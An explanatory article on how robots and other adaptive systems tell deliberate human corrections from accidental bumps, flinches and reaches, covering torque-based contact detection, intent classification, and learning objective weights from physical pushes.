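# Distinguishing deliberate corrections from incidental human interference

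## What is a deliberate correction, and what can be mistaken for one?

A deliberate correction is an action a person takes to change what a system is doing or will do. Incidental interference is human behavior that affects a system but wasn't meant as a correction, such as a bump, a flinch or a stray click. Robots, recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or post), chatbots and voice assistants all adjust to the people around them, so they all need to tell the two apart. This is difficult because sensors and logs record what happened but not why. A force sensor measures the size and direction of a push, and a click log records the item and the time.

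Robotics treats the problem most exactly, partly because a push is easy to measure. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The person's hand touches the arm, and the arm moves.

### Why the hand moved the arm

A person might think the robot arm is carrying a cup too high and push the arm down. This is the clearest kind of deliberate correction, because the person pushes in the direction they want the cup to go.

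A deliberate push may also be clumsy. Losey and colleagues used an arm with seven joints, and someone pressing such an arm toward the table can easily twist the gripper on the way, so the cup tilts as it comes down.

A push can also concern something the robot doesn't measure. Suppose the robot tracks only the cup's height and tilt, and the person pushes the arm sideways because its path crosses an open laptop. If the push also happens to lift the arm a few centimetres, the robot can only interpret it as a sign that the person wants the cup higher.

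Accidental bumps can also be mistaken for corrections. *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (Lehmann, Rojik and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which a Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, moved through a crowd. The contacts were incidental and consisted of impacts, pushes and clamps. Of these, 70% were on the robot's arms and hands, which are also the parts people would take hold of on purpose.

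People also flinch when a robot moves toward them. In *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021), 29 people did a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby and occasionally approached them, stopping 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two coders searched the video for signs of startle or surprise, such as jerked shoulders, twitches, freezing and widened eyes. The first approach, which nobody expected, drew significantly more of these reactions than the later ones. The team then built a speed limiter to keep such reactions to 15% of approaches and tested it on eleven people. By the team's count, it worked at five of six distances. When the arm came right up to the tablet's edge, about 4 centimetres from the person's fingertips, one coder saw a reaction in 25% of cases and the other in 50%, even though the arm was moving at only 3 centimetres a second. These figures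 do not show how often a hand would strike the arm, because widened eyes alone counted as a reaction.

Finally, the person may be reaching for the sugar bowl behind the arm, or for the coffee itself. *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation* (2020) describes a robot that opens its hand as soon as the force in its joints shows that a person has grasped the object on offer. A tug is the cue to let go during a handover, but halfway across the table it could come from someone who has lost their balance, and a robot that let go would drop the coffee. The paper suggests using the stage of the task to distinguish intended from unintended contact.

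### Three questions that people tend to merge

Sorting these cases only into "on purpose" and "by accident" conflates three questions that have different answers.

The bump and the flinch were not meant to influence the robot, but even deliberate touch is not always a correction. *Mirror Skin* (2025), a paper on robots that display where they are about to touch someone, notes that people touch robots to express emotion as well as to guide or instruct them. A friendly pat on the arm is deliberate but has nothing to do with the cup, so even a perfect detector of purposeful touch would still mistake some pats for corrections.

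A single movement can be intentional in one of its effects and unintentional in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates this with an example from Donald Davidson, in which someone flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. All three descriptions are true of the same movement, but it is intentional only under the first two. Similarly, in the clumsy push, the person meant to lower the cup but not to tilt it, though one hand movement did both. Whether the push was deliberate therefore depends on which effect is being asked about.

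An act can carry information even if the person meant nothing by it. In *Signaling*, Smaldino (2024) explains how biologists distinguish signals from cues. A signal's function is to change someone else's behavior to the sender's benefit. A cue is a trait or behavior that others can exploit, although the sender typically gains nothing from it and does not intend it. For example, a limp marks an injured deer as easy prey for a wolf. Cartmill compares this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expression a person gives and the expression a person gives off.

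As a cue, a flinch is decent evidence that the arm came too close or too fast, and Kirschner and colleagues used it to set speed limits. It is no evidence of where the cup should go, even if the flinching hand knocked the arm to the left. A robot can therefore go wrong by ignoring the flinch or by learning from it to place the cup further left.

| What happened | Did the person mean to influence the robot? | What did the person mean to change? | What could the robot learn? |
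|---|---|---|---|
| Clean push | Yes | The cup's height | Carry the cup lower |
| Clumsy push | Yes | The cup's height | Carry it lower; nothing about tilt |
| Push away from the laptop | Yes | The distance to the laptop | Something is wrong with the path, though the robot cannot represent what |
| Bump | No | Nothing | At most, that people pass here |
| Flinch | No | Nothing | The arm came too close or too fast |
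| Reach for the sugar | No | Where the sugar is | The arm is in the way |

### Features, weights and the objective

To learn anything from a push, a robot needs a way to represent what a person might want. The usual way is a weighted sum. A feature is a measurable aspect of behavior, such as how close the cup stays to the table. A weight is a number that fixes how much that feature counts. Together they make up the objective, which Losey and colleagues write for a whole path as

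R(path) = θ · Φ(path)

where Φ is the list of feature totals along the path and θ (theta) is the list of weights. The robot plans whichever path scores highest.

In a made-up example, a robot scores each path from 0 to 1 on closeness to the table and on keeping the cup upright. A high, steady path gets 0.3 and 0.9, and a low, slightly wobbly one gets 0.8 and 0.7. With weights of 0.2 on closeness and 0.8 on uprightness, the high path scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.72. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the low path scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. Only the weights differ between the two cases, not the robot's skills or the table's position, and the person who pushes the arm down is in effect objecting to the weights.

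The hypothesis space is the set of objectives the learner can consider. Here it consists of all possible pairs of weights on closeness and uprightness. None of these pairs amounts to "stay away from the laptop", so the learner cannot learn that from any number of pushes.

### The noisily rational model

The robot also needs a link between what people want and what they do. People act on their preferences imperfectly, and roboticists usually capture this with a noisily rational model: people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula of this type can cover demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off:

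P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

An action's value is the reward, under a given set of weights, for the robot behavior it causes. The action's probability is the expression for that action divided by the sum of the same expression over every action the person could have taken. The rationality coefficient β (beta) sets how closely the person's behavior follows value. When β is zero, every action is equally likely.

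Suppose a person can either press the arm down or leave it alone. If they want the cup lower, pressing is worth 1 and leaving it alone is worth 0. The model gives a 62% chance that they press when β is 0.5, and a 99.3% chance when β is 5.

The robot runs this in reverse to infer what the person wants. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to "this person wants the cup lower" and "this person likes the cup where it is", with the two values swapped under the second hypothesis. If it then detects a press, the probability that the person wants the cup lower rises to 99.3% at a β of 5, but only to 62% at a β of 0.5. The same push can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on the β that the designers chose or the robot had to estimate.

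Setting β to zero makes the push equally likely under every objective, so the robot learns nothing from it. This treats contact as random disturbance, which suits a bump fairly well but suits the reach for the sugar badly, because a reach is well aimed, but at something outside the robot's task. A low β also doesn't help for long if the person takes sugar every day. If the robot counts each contact as independent evidence, ten identical reaches at a β of 0.5 make it 99.3% sure of a false conclusion, exactly as confident as one reach at a β of 5 would.

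The formula also assumes that the person chose among several options, but someone who stumbles into the arm did not choose between pushing and not pushing. Somebody has to specify the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get them wrong because they are usually implicit. They acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse objective than a designer could have written by hand.

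### From disturbance to evidence

For a long time robotics had little use for this distinction, because the aim was to avoid contact. Physical safety traditionally meant preventing any unintentional or unwanted touch, for instance with zones that kept robots and people apart (*The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction*, 2024). The early vocabulary reflected that aim. *A survey of Tactile Human–Robot Interactions* (Argall and Billard, 2010) traces the term "physical interference", which one research group applied to every contact with a human and later broadened to include intended contact. The survey itself sorts contact by whether it interferes with what a robot is doing, contributes to it, or helps to develop new behavior. Most of the work up to then concerned the first two roles.

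When robots had to share space with people, the standard approach was impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring. The arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. Other controllers resisted the push, or let the arm go limp so the person could steer it. Losey and colleagues point out that under all of these controllers the robot's objective stays fixed, and the robot resumes its plan once the person lets go.

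Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated the weights as unknown to the robot and each push as an observation about them. The reasoning, explained in Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), is that if a person had to step in, the original objective cannot have been quite right. Ten people tried the learning robot and an impedance-controlled one on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table, and going around a laptop instead of over it. With the learning robot, task performance was significantly better, and people used significantly less effort and spent significantly less time interacting.

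That is good evidence that ignoring real corrections wastes people's effort. It is weak evidence about accidental bumps, because in every task the robot started with a wrong objective and the participants' job was to fix it, so the experimenters knew in advance that the contact was deliberate. A robot in a shared workspace doesn't know this in advance, so *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) has the robot classify each contact first, then yield to the intentional ones and move away from the accidental ones.

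### Over-reading and under-reading

Over-reading means treating incidental behavior, or an incidental part of a deliberate act, as a correction or instruction. Under-reading means ignoring or discounting behavior that a person meant as one.

A robot reads too much into a clumsy push if it treats every effect of the push as intended and infers that the person prefers a tilted cup. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. A spring-like arm makes the opposite mistake and learns nothing from a correction. If someone grabs it to stop a spill and then lets go, it goes back to spilling.

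Recommenders can also mistake incidental behavior for a preference. Meta shows some Instagram and Facebook users a list of the interests it has inferred about them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 such entries accurate. Of the entries that users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without any personal interest, which is about one in twenty of all the displayed interests. These errors remained even after a filter required at least three supporting events in the person's history, so repeated viewing did not always indicate interest.

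A system may under-read a deliberate correction by giving it too little weight. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. The most common explicit feedback was marking a post "Not interested", which 21 of them reported. Two said they often had to repeat this plain correction several times before similar posts became noticeably rarer. Neither could see inside the algorithm, and one suspected that the platform was cutting back gradually on purpose.

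When a chatbot treats a passing remark as a standing instruction, the usual cause is memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested chat models with and without systems that store facts about the user, and the versions without memory were consistently the best at not forcing personal details into a reply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes Sichuan food, which is irrelevant when they ask about the weather but might matter when they order dinner. A chatbot that mentions the food in a weather forecast has made this mistake. If the user is vegetarian, however, that should govern every food order, and a chatbot that suggests beef has given that fact too little weight. An explicit ban leaves even less room for interpretation, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), another benchmark, checks whether assistants avoid mentioning preferences that the user has told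 them not to use.

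## How does a robot tell a purposeful push from an accidental collision?

When something touches a moving robot arm, the robot has to detect the contact, locate it, estimate the force, classify the contact, and react. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) adds a phase before these five steps, when the robot tries to avoid the contact, and one after them, when it decides whether to resume its task.

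They also point out that the first three jobs don't depend on context. A push of 10 newtons at the elbow is the same push whether or not the person meant it. Classification and the later jobs depend on context, such as the task under way and what the person is doing.

### Detecting a touch without skin

Few arms have touch-sensitive skin, but many can measure or estimate the torque (turning force) at each joint. The robot's software also holds a model of the arm's own mechanics, which predicts the torque that its current motion should need. Any difference must come from outside:

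external torque ≈ measured torque − torque predicted from the robot's own motion

Song, Liang and Zheng (2025) use this plain subtraction in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The prediction needs the arm's acceleration, which is a weakness because robots usually calculate acceleration by differentiating joint positions twice, and this adds noise and delay.

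Momentum gets around this, because it needs only velocity. The generalized momentum p is the arm's mass matrix multiplied by its joint velocities. The motors, gravity and friction change p at a rate the robot can predict, so any further change must come from contact. Mohammad, Habich and colleagues (2025), in *SafePR*, use a residual of this kind. For an arm that starts at rest, it has the form

r(t) = K [ p(t) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ_motor − β + r) ds ]

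where τ_motor is the torque from the motors, β collects gravity, friction and the effects of the arm's own speed, and K is a gain that the designers choose. Differentiating both sides gives

dr/dt = K (τ_external − r)

so r keeps moving toward the true external torque. Suppose K is 50 per second and someone suddenly applies a steady 4 newton-metres. The residual reaches about 2.5 after 20 milliseconds and 3.8 after 60. A larger K makes it faster but lets more noise through.

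The residual is never zero, even with nobody near the robot, because friction varies and models are imperfect. The robot therefore needs a threshold, but one high enough to prevent false alarms also hides light touches. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *CoPRE*, using two arms without dedicated torque sensors to push stacks of books. Their detector, which learns the expected torques from contact-free motion, caught 74.1% of contacts on the first arm and 82.2% on the second. A detector built on a standard mechanical model caught none on the first and 42.2% on the second. With the lightest stack, which took about 1.5 newtons to shift, the new detector caught only 55.6% of contacts on the second arm. The tests used books rather than people, but a cheap arm could clearly miss a gentle correction, leaving it no contact to classify as deliberate or accidental.

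### Subtracting the task, then finding the hand

The residual also includes forces from the task itself. A table pushes back on a robot wiping it, and a mug gets heavier as someone fills it. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) record wiping and pouring five times each with nobody touching the arm. They fit a statistical profile of the expected force at each moment of the task and subtract that profile from later measurements. If the residual is 6 newton-metres at a moment when wiping normally produces 5, they attribute the remaining 1 to human contact.

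Without that step, the robot would mistake its contact with the table for a person leaning on it throughout the job. But the profile is indexed by time, so a robot running a second late could still make this mistake.

The robot can also use these torques to locate the contact. A push on one link loads the joints between that link and the base, but hardly affects those further out. Song, Liang and Zheng look for the last joint with a clear residual. If joints 1 to 4 show one and joints 5 to 7 don't, the hand is on the fourth link. The software then searches along that link for the position and force that best reproduce the measured torques. This assumes a single point of contact, so the method becomes unreliable when a person holds the arm with both hands.

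### Cues that separate a push from a knock

A guiding hand tends to build up force gradually, while a collision increases it suddenly. Bargsten and Kirchner (2023), in *Actuator-level motion and contact episode learning and classification using adaptive resonance theory*, describe earlier work by Cho and colleagues that used the rate of change of torque to tell the two apart.

A jump also shows up in the frequency spectrum, which breaks a signal down into slow and fast oscillations. Kouris and colleagues (2018) classified a contact as a collision if the high-frequency components of the external force exceeded a threshold, and as hand guidance otherwise. Bargsten and Kirchner report that Kouris and colleagues later tracked how quickly the overall size of the spectrum changed, to shorten the delay between impact and detection.

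Both cues measure how abrupt a contact is, which doesn't establish whether someone meant it, since a deliberate tap is also abrupt. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, trained networks to recognize taps, pushes and grabs from joint sensors alone. With the arm in a pose used in training, the best two networks named about 96% and 94% of the gestures correctly. In a new pose, both exceeded 95% accuracy in detecting contact and in naming the gesture, while the gesture accuracy of two networks that processed the raw signal whole fell from about 92% to under 72%. One of the best two used frequencies, but the other used only short overlapping slices of the signal, so the slicing may matter more than the frequencies.

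These networks have no category for accidents, so they can only label an elbow knocking the arm as a tap, push or grab. An accident can also have the same gentle profile as hand guidance, for example when a person backs slowly into the arm while talking to a colleague.

The location of contact helps a robot tell a purposeful push from an accidental collision. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes a mobile robot that identifies which part of the human body is touching it and uses this to separate intentional actions from collisions. People rarely steer a robot with their back. Knowing only which part of the robot was touched is less useful, since most accidental contacts with the Pepper robot in a crowd were on its arms and hands.

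A pressure-sensitive skin could further help the robot identify what is touching it, because a hand closed around a link leaves a different pressure pattern from a hip or a forearm. Albini and Cannata worked on recognizing human hands from these patterns in 2020. But skins are still awkward to fit, and Song, Liang and Zheng list curved surfaces, wiring, power supply and damage from impacts among the obstacles. A skin also can't distinguish a guiding hand from one that flew up in surprise.

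Cameras can also show where the person was looking and whether they were reaching for the arm. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) lists gaze among the signals of intent, along with posture, force, touch and physiological measurements. Someone who looks at the gripper and reaches for it probably means to touch it. But people also correct robots by feel in places where neither they nor a camera can see well, and there the lack of a glance is little evidence that the contact was accidental.

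### How the robot provokes the contact

Involuntary movements are harder to classify, because a startled person may touch the robot with a hand exactly where someone correcting it would. The robot can also use its own behavior just before the contact as evidence.

Kirschner and colleagues studied how startled reactions depend on a robot's distance and speed, because earlier research had linked both to how safe people feel near a robot. Their speed limiter allowed about 40 centimetres a second when the arm was stopping 25 centimetres from the tablet, and progressively less for closer approaches. They built it without data from each participant's first, unexpected approach, so its 15% target applies to people who already know that the arm will come toward them. A visitor who has never seen it move would probably flinch more often.

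When a robot approaches quickly and closely, a person can be more likely to flinch, but a deliberate correction also becomes more likely because this is when people have the best reason to push back. A robot that discounted all contact after such an approach could therefore ignore real corrections.

### Two networks and five people

Lippi and colleagues combined detection, classification and reaction on a real seven-joint arm. They trained two recurrent neural networks, which process a signal step by step and retain information from earlier steps. The first network detects whether a person is touching the arm from the size of the torque left over after subtracting the torque due to the task. If someone is, the second classifies the contact as intentional or accidental from the size of the estimated force. Neither network receives the direction of the push, so they can't use the fact that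 a correction is usually in a sensible direction.

One person provided all the training data, about fourteen and a half minutes for the first network and just over five for the second. The team then tested both networks on that person and four others.

| Decision | Person in the training data | Four new people |
|---|---|---|
| Contact or no contact | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Intentional or accidental | 89.3% | 81.6% |

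The second decision is harder, and accuracy on it drops more when the network is tested on new people. The network scored 81.6% on their contact samples. About 70% of those samples were intentional, so a program that always answered "intentional" would have scored about 70%, which makes the network's improvement real but not huge. The network mistook between 27% and 34% of the accidental samples for intentional ones (a range because the published table doesn't label its axes), and the opposite mistake was rarer.

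Part of the error comes from the scoring, which judged every 20-millisecond sample separately. A network needs several samples to recognize a contact, so the first samples of each contact tend to be scored as errors. In one wiping trial, the robot recognized an intentional push in under a second. Lippi and colleagues argue that such delays don't undermine the collaboration. That may be true of wiping a table, but an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second can travel most of those 25 centimetres before it reacts.

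### Newer systems ask what the push meant

More recent work has moved on to finer questions. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, interpret short pushes during the disassembly of a desktop computer, where the robot hands over tools and places parts. Their system first smooths the residual and declares a contact only after a run of consecutive samples above a threshold. It then sorts the contact into one of five instructions:

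- guide: bend the path in the direction of the push
- yield: keep a wider safety margin
- slow: reduce speed
- stop: hold still
- switch: go to the other target

The consecutive-sample rule removes sensor noise and very brief touches, but it doesn't establish intent. A person who leans on the arm for a second passes the test, and someone who gives it a quick deliberate tap may fail. As with the tactile gestures, the system has no class for accidents, so it treats every contact that lasts long enough as an instruction. The contacts in the data lasted between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds, so they included nothing like a glancing bump.

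Within those limits, the system works well. It scored 0.904 on macro-F1, which combines the share of cases found in each class with the share of labels that were right, then averages across classes; 1 is perfect. With only the force and the planned speed, it scored 0.583. Adding the distance to the edge of the work zone raised the score to 0.712, and adding how well the push lined up with the possible targets and with the way out of the zone raised it to 0.841. The state of the task and the place of contact brought it to 0.904. "Guide" and "yield" remained the hardest to separate, since people express both by pushing the arm sideways.

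So force alone is fairly weak evidence of what a person wants, and most of the remaining evidence comes from the surroundings. The same is probably true of telling corrections from accidents, though this experiment can't show that.

The 0.904 score does not show progress over the 81.6% from 2021, because the two systems perform different tasks. The TATIC team also split their data by robot trajectory and not by person, so the same people may appear in both training and test data. They did test new workspace layouts, where the score fell only to 0.871. The tactile gesture networks were tested on a new pose. Neither paper reports results on people left out of the training data. Lippi and colleagues' classifier lost almost eight percentage points in that test.

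Not every project leaves out the accident class. The thesis *Intent Classification during Human-Robot Contact* proposes a classifier that distinguishes between several kinds of intentional contact, accidental contact and no contact. A robot that shares a room with people needs something like this, because otherwise the more instructions it can recognize, the more ways it can misinterpret a bump.

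### Are staged accidents like real ones?

Training a classifier to recognize accidental collisions requires recorded examples, and real ones are scarce. Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025), in *LiHRA*, a dataset for monitoring risk around robots, note that an earlier dataset recorded real unintended collisions, but that these were too rare and too minor to use for developing new methods. They therefore staged collisions in three of their six scenarios, where the arm hits a person who is distracted or looking away. They told the actors to behave as realistically as possible, as if the robot had hit them by accident.

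Lippi and colleagues also staged their accidental contacts. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), they used 5.6-kilogram buckets hung from the ceiling in place of a human arm. This is reasonable for measuring impact, but a bucket can't flinch, grab hold or try to push back.

The direct test would be to train a classifier on staged accidents and then try it on real ones. Lippi and colleagues didn't do this. Testing on four new users isn't a substitute, because those users' accidents were also staged.

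Indirect evidence suggests that the difference between staged and real accidents matters, since Kirschner and colleagues' participants startled most when they didn't expect the arm. An actor who knows a collision is coming is like a participant at a later approach, or even more prepared. Staged data are therefore likely to contain too little startle, the part of a real accident that most resembles a sudden deliberate push. A classifier could score well on such data by learning how people act out accidents.

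Labels can also come from simulation. *Toward context aware contact classification using physics based semantic knowledge*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a classifier for the humanoid robot Rollin' Justin whose labels come from physics simulations run in advance. This saves a lot of manual labelling and suits the question of whether a contact belongs to the robot's task. But the simulations don't include the person's reasons, so they can't settle whether a real person meant to push.

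### Comply, retreat or stop

Once the robot has classified the contact, it has to do something. Lippi and colleagues' arm has three responses to touch:

- If someone deliberately pushes the gripper, the arm goes along with the hand, like a mass moving through thick fluid.
- If someone deliberately pushes further up the arm, the joints rearrange themselves while the gripper carries on with its task.
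- If the contact was an accident, the arm backs away until it is roughly 40 centimetres from the person.

The paper states explicitly that the first response assumes a person who deliberately touches the gripper wants to correct the task. A friendly pat on the gripper would therefore be enough to move the cup.

Responding wrongly to contact can be worse than not responding. If someone grabs the gripper because the coffee is about to spill and the robot classifies the grab as an accident, it pulls away from the person who could have prevented the spill. If someone stumbles against the arm and the robot treats the contact as deliberate, the arm gives way under their weight and the coffee spills. The risks are greater with a humanoid. *SixthSense* (2026) demonstrates a robot that stands up when a user pulls its arm, which is a natural way to signal that it should stand, but the same response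 is dangerous if the person grabbed the arm to steady themselves.

*The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* gives stopping as an example of a response to accidental collisions. But Haddadin and colleagues warn that simply stopping, which seems like a safe compromise, may block or constrain the person. If someone's hand is caught between two links, for example, the arm needs to open to free it.

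For this reason, SafePR distinguishes collisions from clamping without trying to infer intent. Its parallel robot has several legs that jointly move a platform. After a collision the robot retracts, and after clamping it opens the structure that has trapped the person. Mohammad and colleagues tested it on 72 real contacts at speeds of up to 1.5 metres a second, and the robot detected and ended each one within 25 to 275 milliseconds. They also had to make the escape itself safe, since a careless retreat could drive the robot's legs into each other or into a position where the motors produce large, uncontrolled forces. Humanoids must also stay balanced while they react, as *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* (Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin, 2017) points out.

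These times suggest handling safety separately from learning. A robot can't wait to find out whether contact was deliberate before protecting the person, and often it doesn't need to know. It can decide later what to learn from the contact, so it could move out of the way first and then work out whether the push was a correction.

How a robot should act after a contact is the least developed part of the problem. Haddadin and colleagues call the choice between resuming a task and abandoning it a relatively open problem, and say that joint control alone can't solve it because the choice requires knowledge of the wider situation. The robot that ran into hanging buckets stopped for one second, then carried on if nothing was touching the arm. That rule works for a bucket, but if a person pushed the arm off a bad path and let go, the arm would pause for a second and then continue along the same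 path.

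## When a push is deliberate, which of its effects were intended?

Once a robot has classified a push as deliberate, it still has to work out which effects the person intended. A clumsy push that lowers a cup can also tilt it, pull it toward the person and lengthen its path.

Much of the work on this problem builds on a method from Losey and colleagues. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, compares the features of the bent path with those of the original, and shifts its weights toward the features that increased. It then replans with the new weights and continues.

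### From a push to new weights

A push is a brief force at one point, whereas the weights apply to whole paths. The robot therefore has to guess which path the person had in mind:

intended path = planned path + μ A⁻¹ U

U is the push at the moment it happened and zero at all other times. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. Without A, only the touched point would move, so the cup would have to jump down and straight back up. The A that Losey and colleagues used ties each point to its neighbours and keeps both ends fixed. If a path has five evenly spaced points and someone pushes the middle one down by 10 centimetres, the points on either side drop by 5 centimetres and the ends stay where they are.

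The robot then looks for weights that would explain why someone preferred the bent path. It uses the noisily rational model, with a penalty for effort added:

P(intended path) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(intended path) − λ × distance²)

Here distance is how far the intended path lies from the planned one, and λ sets how much people dislike the effort. To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to add up the same expression over every possible path, which takes too long. Losey and colleagues approximate that sum using the score of the planned path. The effort term doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out and leaves θ · ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the feature totals of the intended path minus those of the planned path.

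If the robot simply maximized θ · ΔΦ, the weights would grow without limit, because bigger weights always make the intended path look better by comparison. So it also pays a penalty for moving away from its current weights, and maximizes

θ · ΔΦ − (distance from the current weights)² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

new weights = current weights + α ΔΦ

In the derivation, the learning rate α is the variance of the robot's initial guess about the weights, so a robot with a less certain guess learns more from each push.

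Suppose α is 0.5, and a push raises closeness to the table by 0.6 and cup tilt by 0.2. The weight on closeness rises by 0.3 and the weight on tilt by 0.1. The robot now carries the cup lower, as the person wanted, but it has also learned to score a tilted cup more highly. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning, because it updates the weight on every feature that changed.

Assuming that people are less reliable shrinks the robot's mistake about tilt, but it shrinks the correct lesson about height by the same proportion. A rationality coefficient β in the model multiplies each step, so a β of 0.5 halves both changes, to 0.15 for height and 0.05 for tilt. The mistake is still a third of the size of the lesson.

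The method takes several shortcuts because an exact solution would have to track the probability of every possible set of weights while the arm is moving. In a small simulation, Losey and colleagues compared it with a fuller solution that is too slow for a real arm. They measured regret, or how much worse the robot does than it would with the right weights. Normalized regret was 0.62 with the fast method and 0.55 with the slow one. That difference is small compared with the much higher regret of a robot that learned nothing.

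In another simulation, the robot bent its path after each push but left its weights alone. The simulated person had to correct this robot more often, because each push fixed only the nearby part of the path. A robot that changes its weights can apply a lesson elsewhere, so if someone pushes it closer to one table, it also moves closer to the next. But an unintended lesson about tilt spreads the same way.

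### Updating only the feature that changed most

To reduce unintended learning, Losey and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the person means to change only one feature at any given moment. The robot guesses which feature that is and updates only its weight.

Ideally, the robot would calculate how its best path would change if each weight changed, then pick the feature whose pattern of changes best matched the push. This would allow for features that naturally go together, such as height and path length. But the calculation is too slow to do during a movement, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight on the feature that the push changed most. In the cup example, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3 and the weight on tilt stays the same.

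With this one-at-a-time learning, a person can still make several corrections during a task. The robot updates its weights at every time step, so someone can lower the cup and then straighten it.

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) treat an update as helpful if it moves the weights closer to the person's true preferences. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 on closeness and 0 on tilt, and the robot starts with 0 on both. One push like the one above helps under both rules, leaving the robot's weights 0.22 away from the true ones with all-at-once learning and 0.20 away with one-at-a-time learning. A second identical push reduces the distance to 0.10 with one-at-a-time learning but leaves it at 0.22 with all-at-once learning, because the growing error on tilt cancels out the progress on closeness.

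Losey and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with all-at-once learning and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning. Much of the extra work went into undoing what the robot had wrongly learned about distance from the person. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules performed identically.

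The simulation favors the one-at-a-time rule because the change the person mainly intended was usually also the largest. If a clumsy push meant to change height changes it by 0.2 and tilt by 0.6, the rule updates only the tilt. All-at-once learning makes the same mistake about tilt but also learns something about height.

Which feature changes most also depends on how the designers scale the features. Suppose a push lowers the cup by 12 centimetres and tilts it by 15 degrees, and the designers divide heights by a range of 60 centimetres. The height change is then 0.2. If they divide tilt by 90 degrees, the tilt change is 0.17 and the robot learns about height. If they divide it by 45, the tilt change is 0.33 and the robot learns about tilt from the same push. Losey and colleagues normalized their features to equal sensitivity, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that equal normalized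 changes matter equally to the person.

### How the two rules did with real people

The ten-person study by Bajcsy and colleagues can't help us choose between the rules, because each task had only one unknown weight. But participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the robot that didn't learn.

Participants didn't find the learning robot more predictable, though. It scored 4.7 for how easy its response was to anticipate and the other robot scored 4.9, a difference that wasn't significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then did things correctly. That makes sense, because a learning arm may change the rest of its plan after one push, which a spring-like arm never does. A person who can't tell what the robot has learned will also find it hard to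 notice when it has learned something they didn't intend.

Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in a study with twelve people and a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The weight on height was wrong in both tasks, and the weight on cup angle was also wrong in one of them.

| | Only the height weight was wrong | Both weights were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match with the true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
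| Cup angle on the learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height on the learned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

The rule assumes that a person intends only one change, yet it did best when people had two things to fix. Losey and colleagues suggest that it helps more as the teaching gets more complex. With two faults, a person who fixes one can easily make the other worse and then has to go back and repair it.

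When only the height was wrong, having the robot learn about one feature at a time kept people from accidentally teaching it the wrong cup angle, but they taught it the height less well. One likely reason is that the cup sometimes tilted more than it dropped, and in those moments the robot learned nothing about height, even though the person meant to correct it.

The practical benefits were also limited. There was no significant difference in interaction time or force, or overall in how well the robot's actual movement matched the ideal one. Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating what they meant to change and as requiring less undoing. But the experimenters had told them which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so their expectations may have affected these ratings. They may also have pushed differently, for instance by fixing one thing at a time when they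 knew the robot would learn that way.

A later study by Mehta and colleagues was less favourable to one-at-a-time learning. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. The robot learned more accurately with the researchers' own method than with one-at-a-time learning, and people spent less time correcting it. Some participants gave up on the one-at-a-time robot after a few corrections, while it was still doing the task badly.

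Their method starts with the ordinary update and adds an adjustment from a neural network. They train the network in advance on simulated people who push imperfectly, so that as many of those pushes as possible move the weights closer to their true values. The designers have to guess what people are likely to want and how they make mistakes. In the study, that guess included the right answers to two of the three tasks. In a simulated version with a robot arm, the method did no better than the alternatives when it was trained on a wrong guess about people's preferences. So much of its advantage probably comes from knowing roughly what people want before they push.

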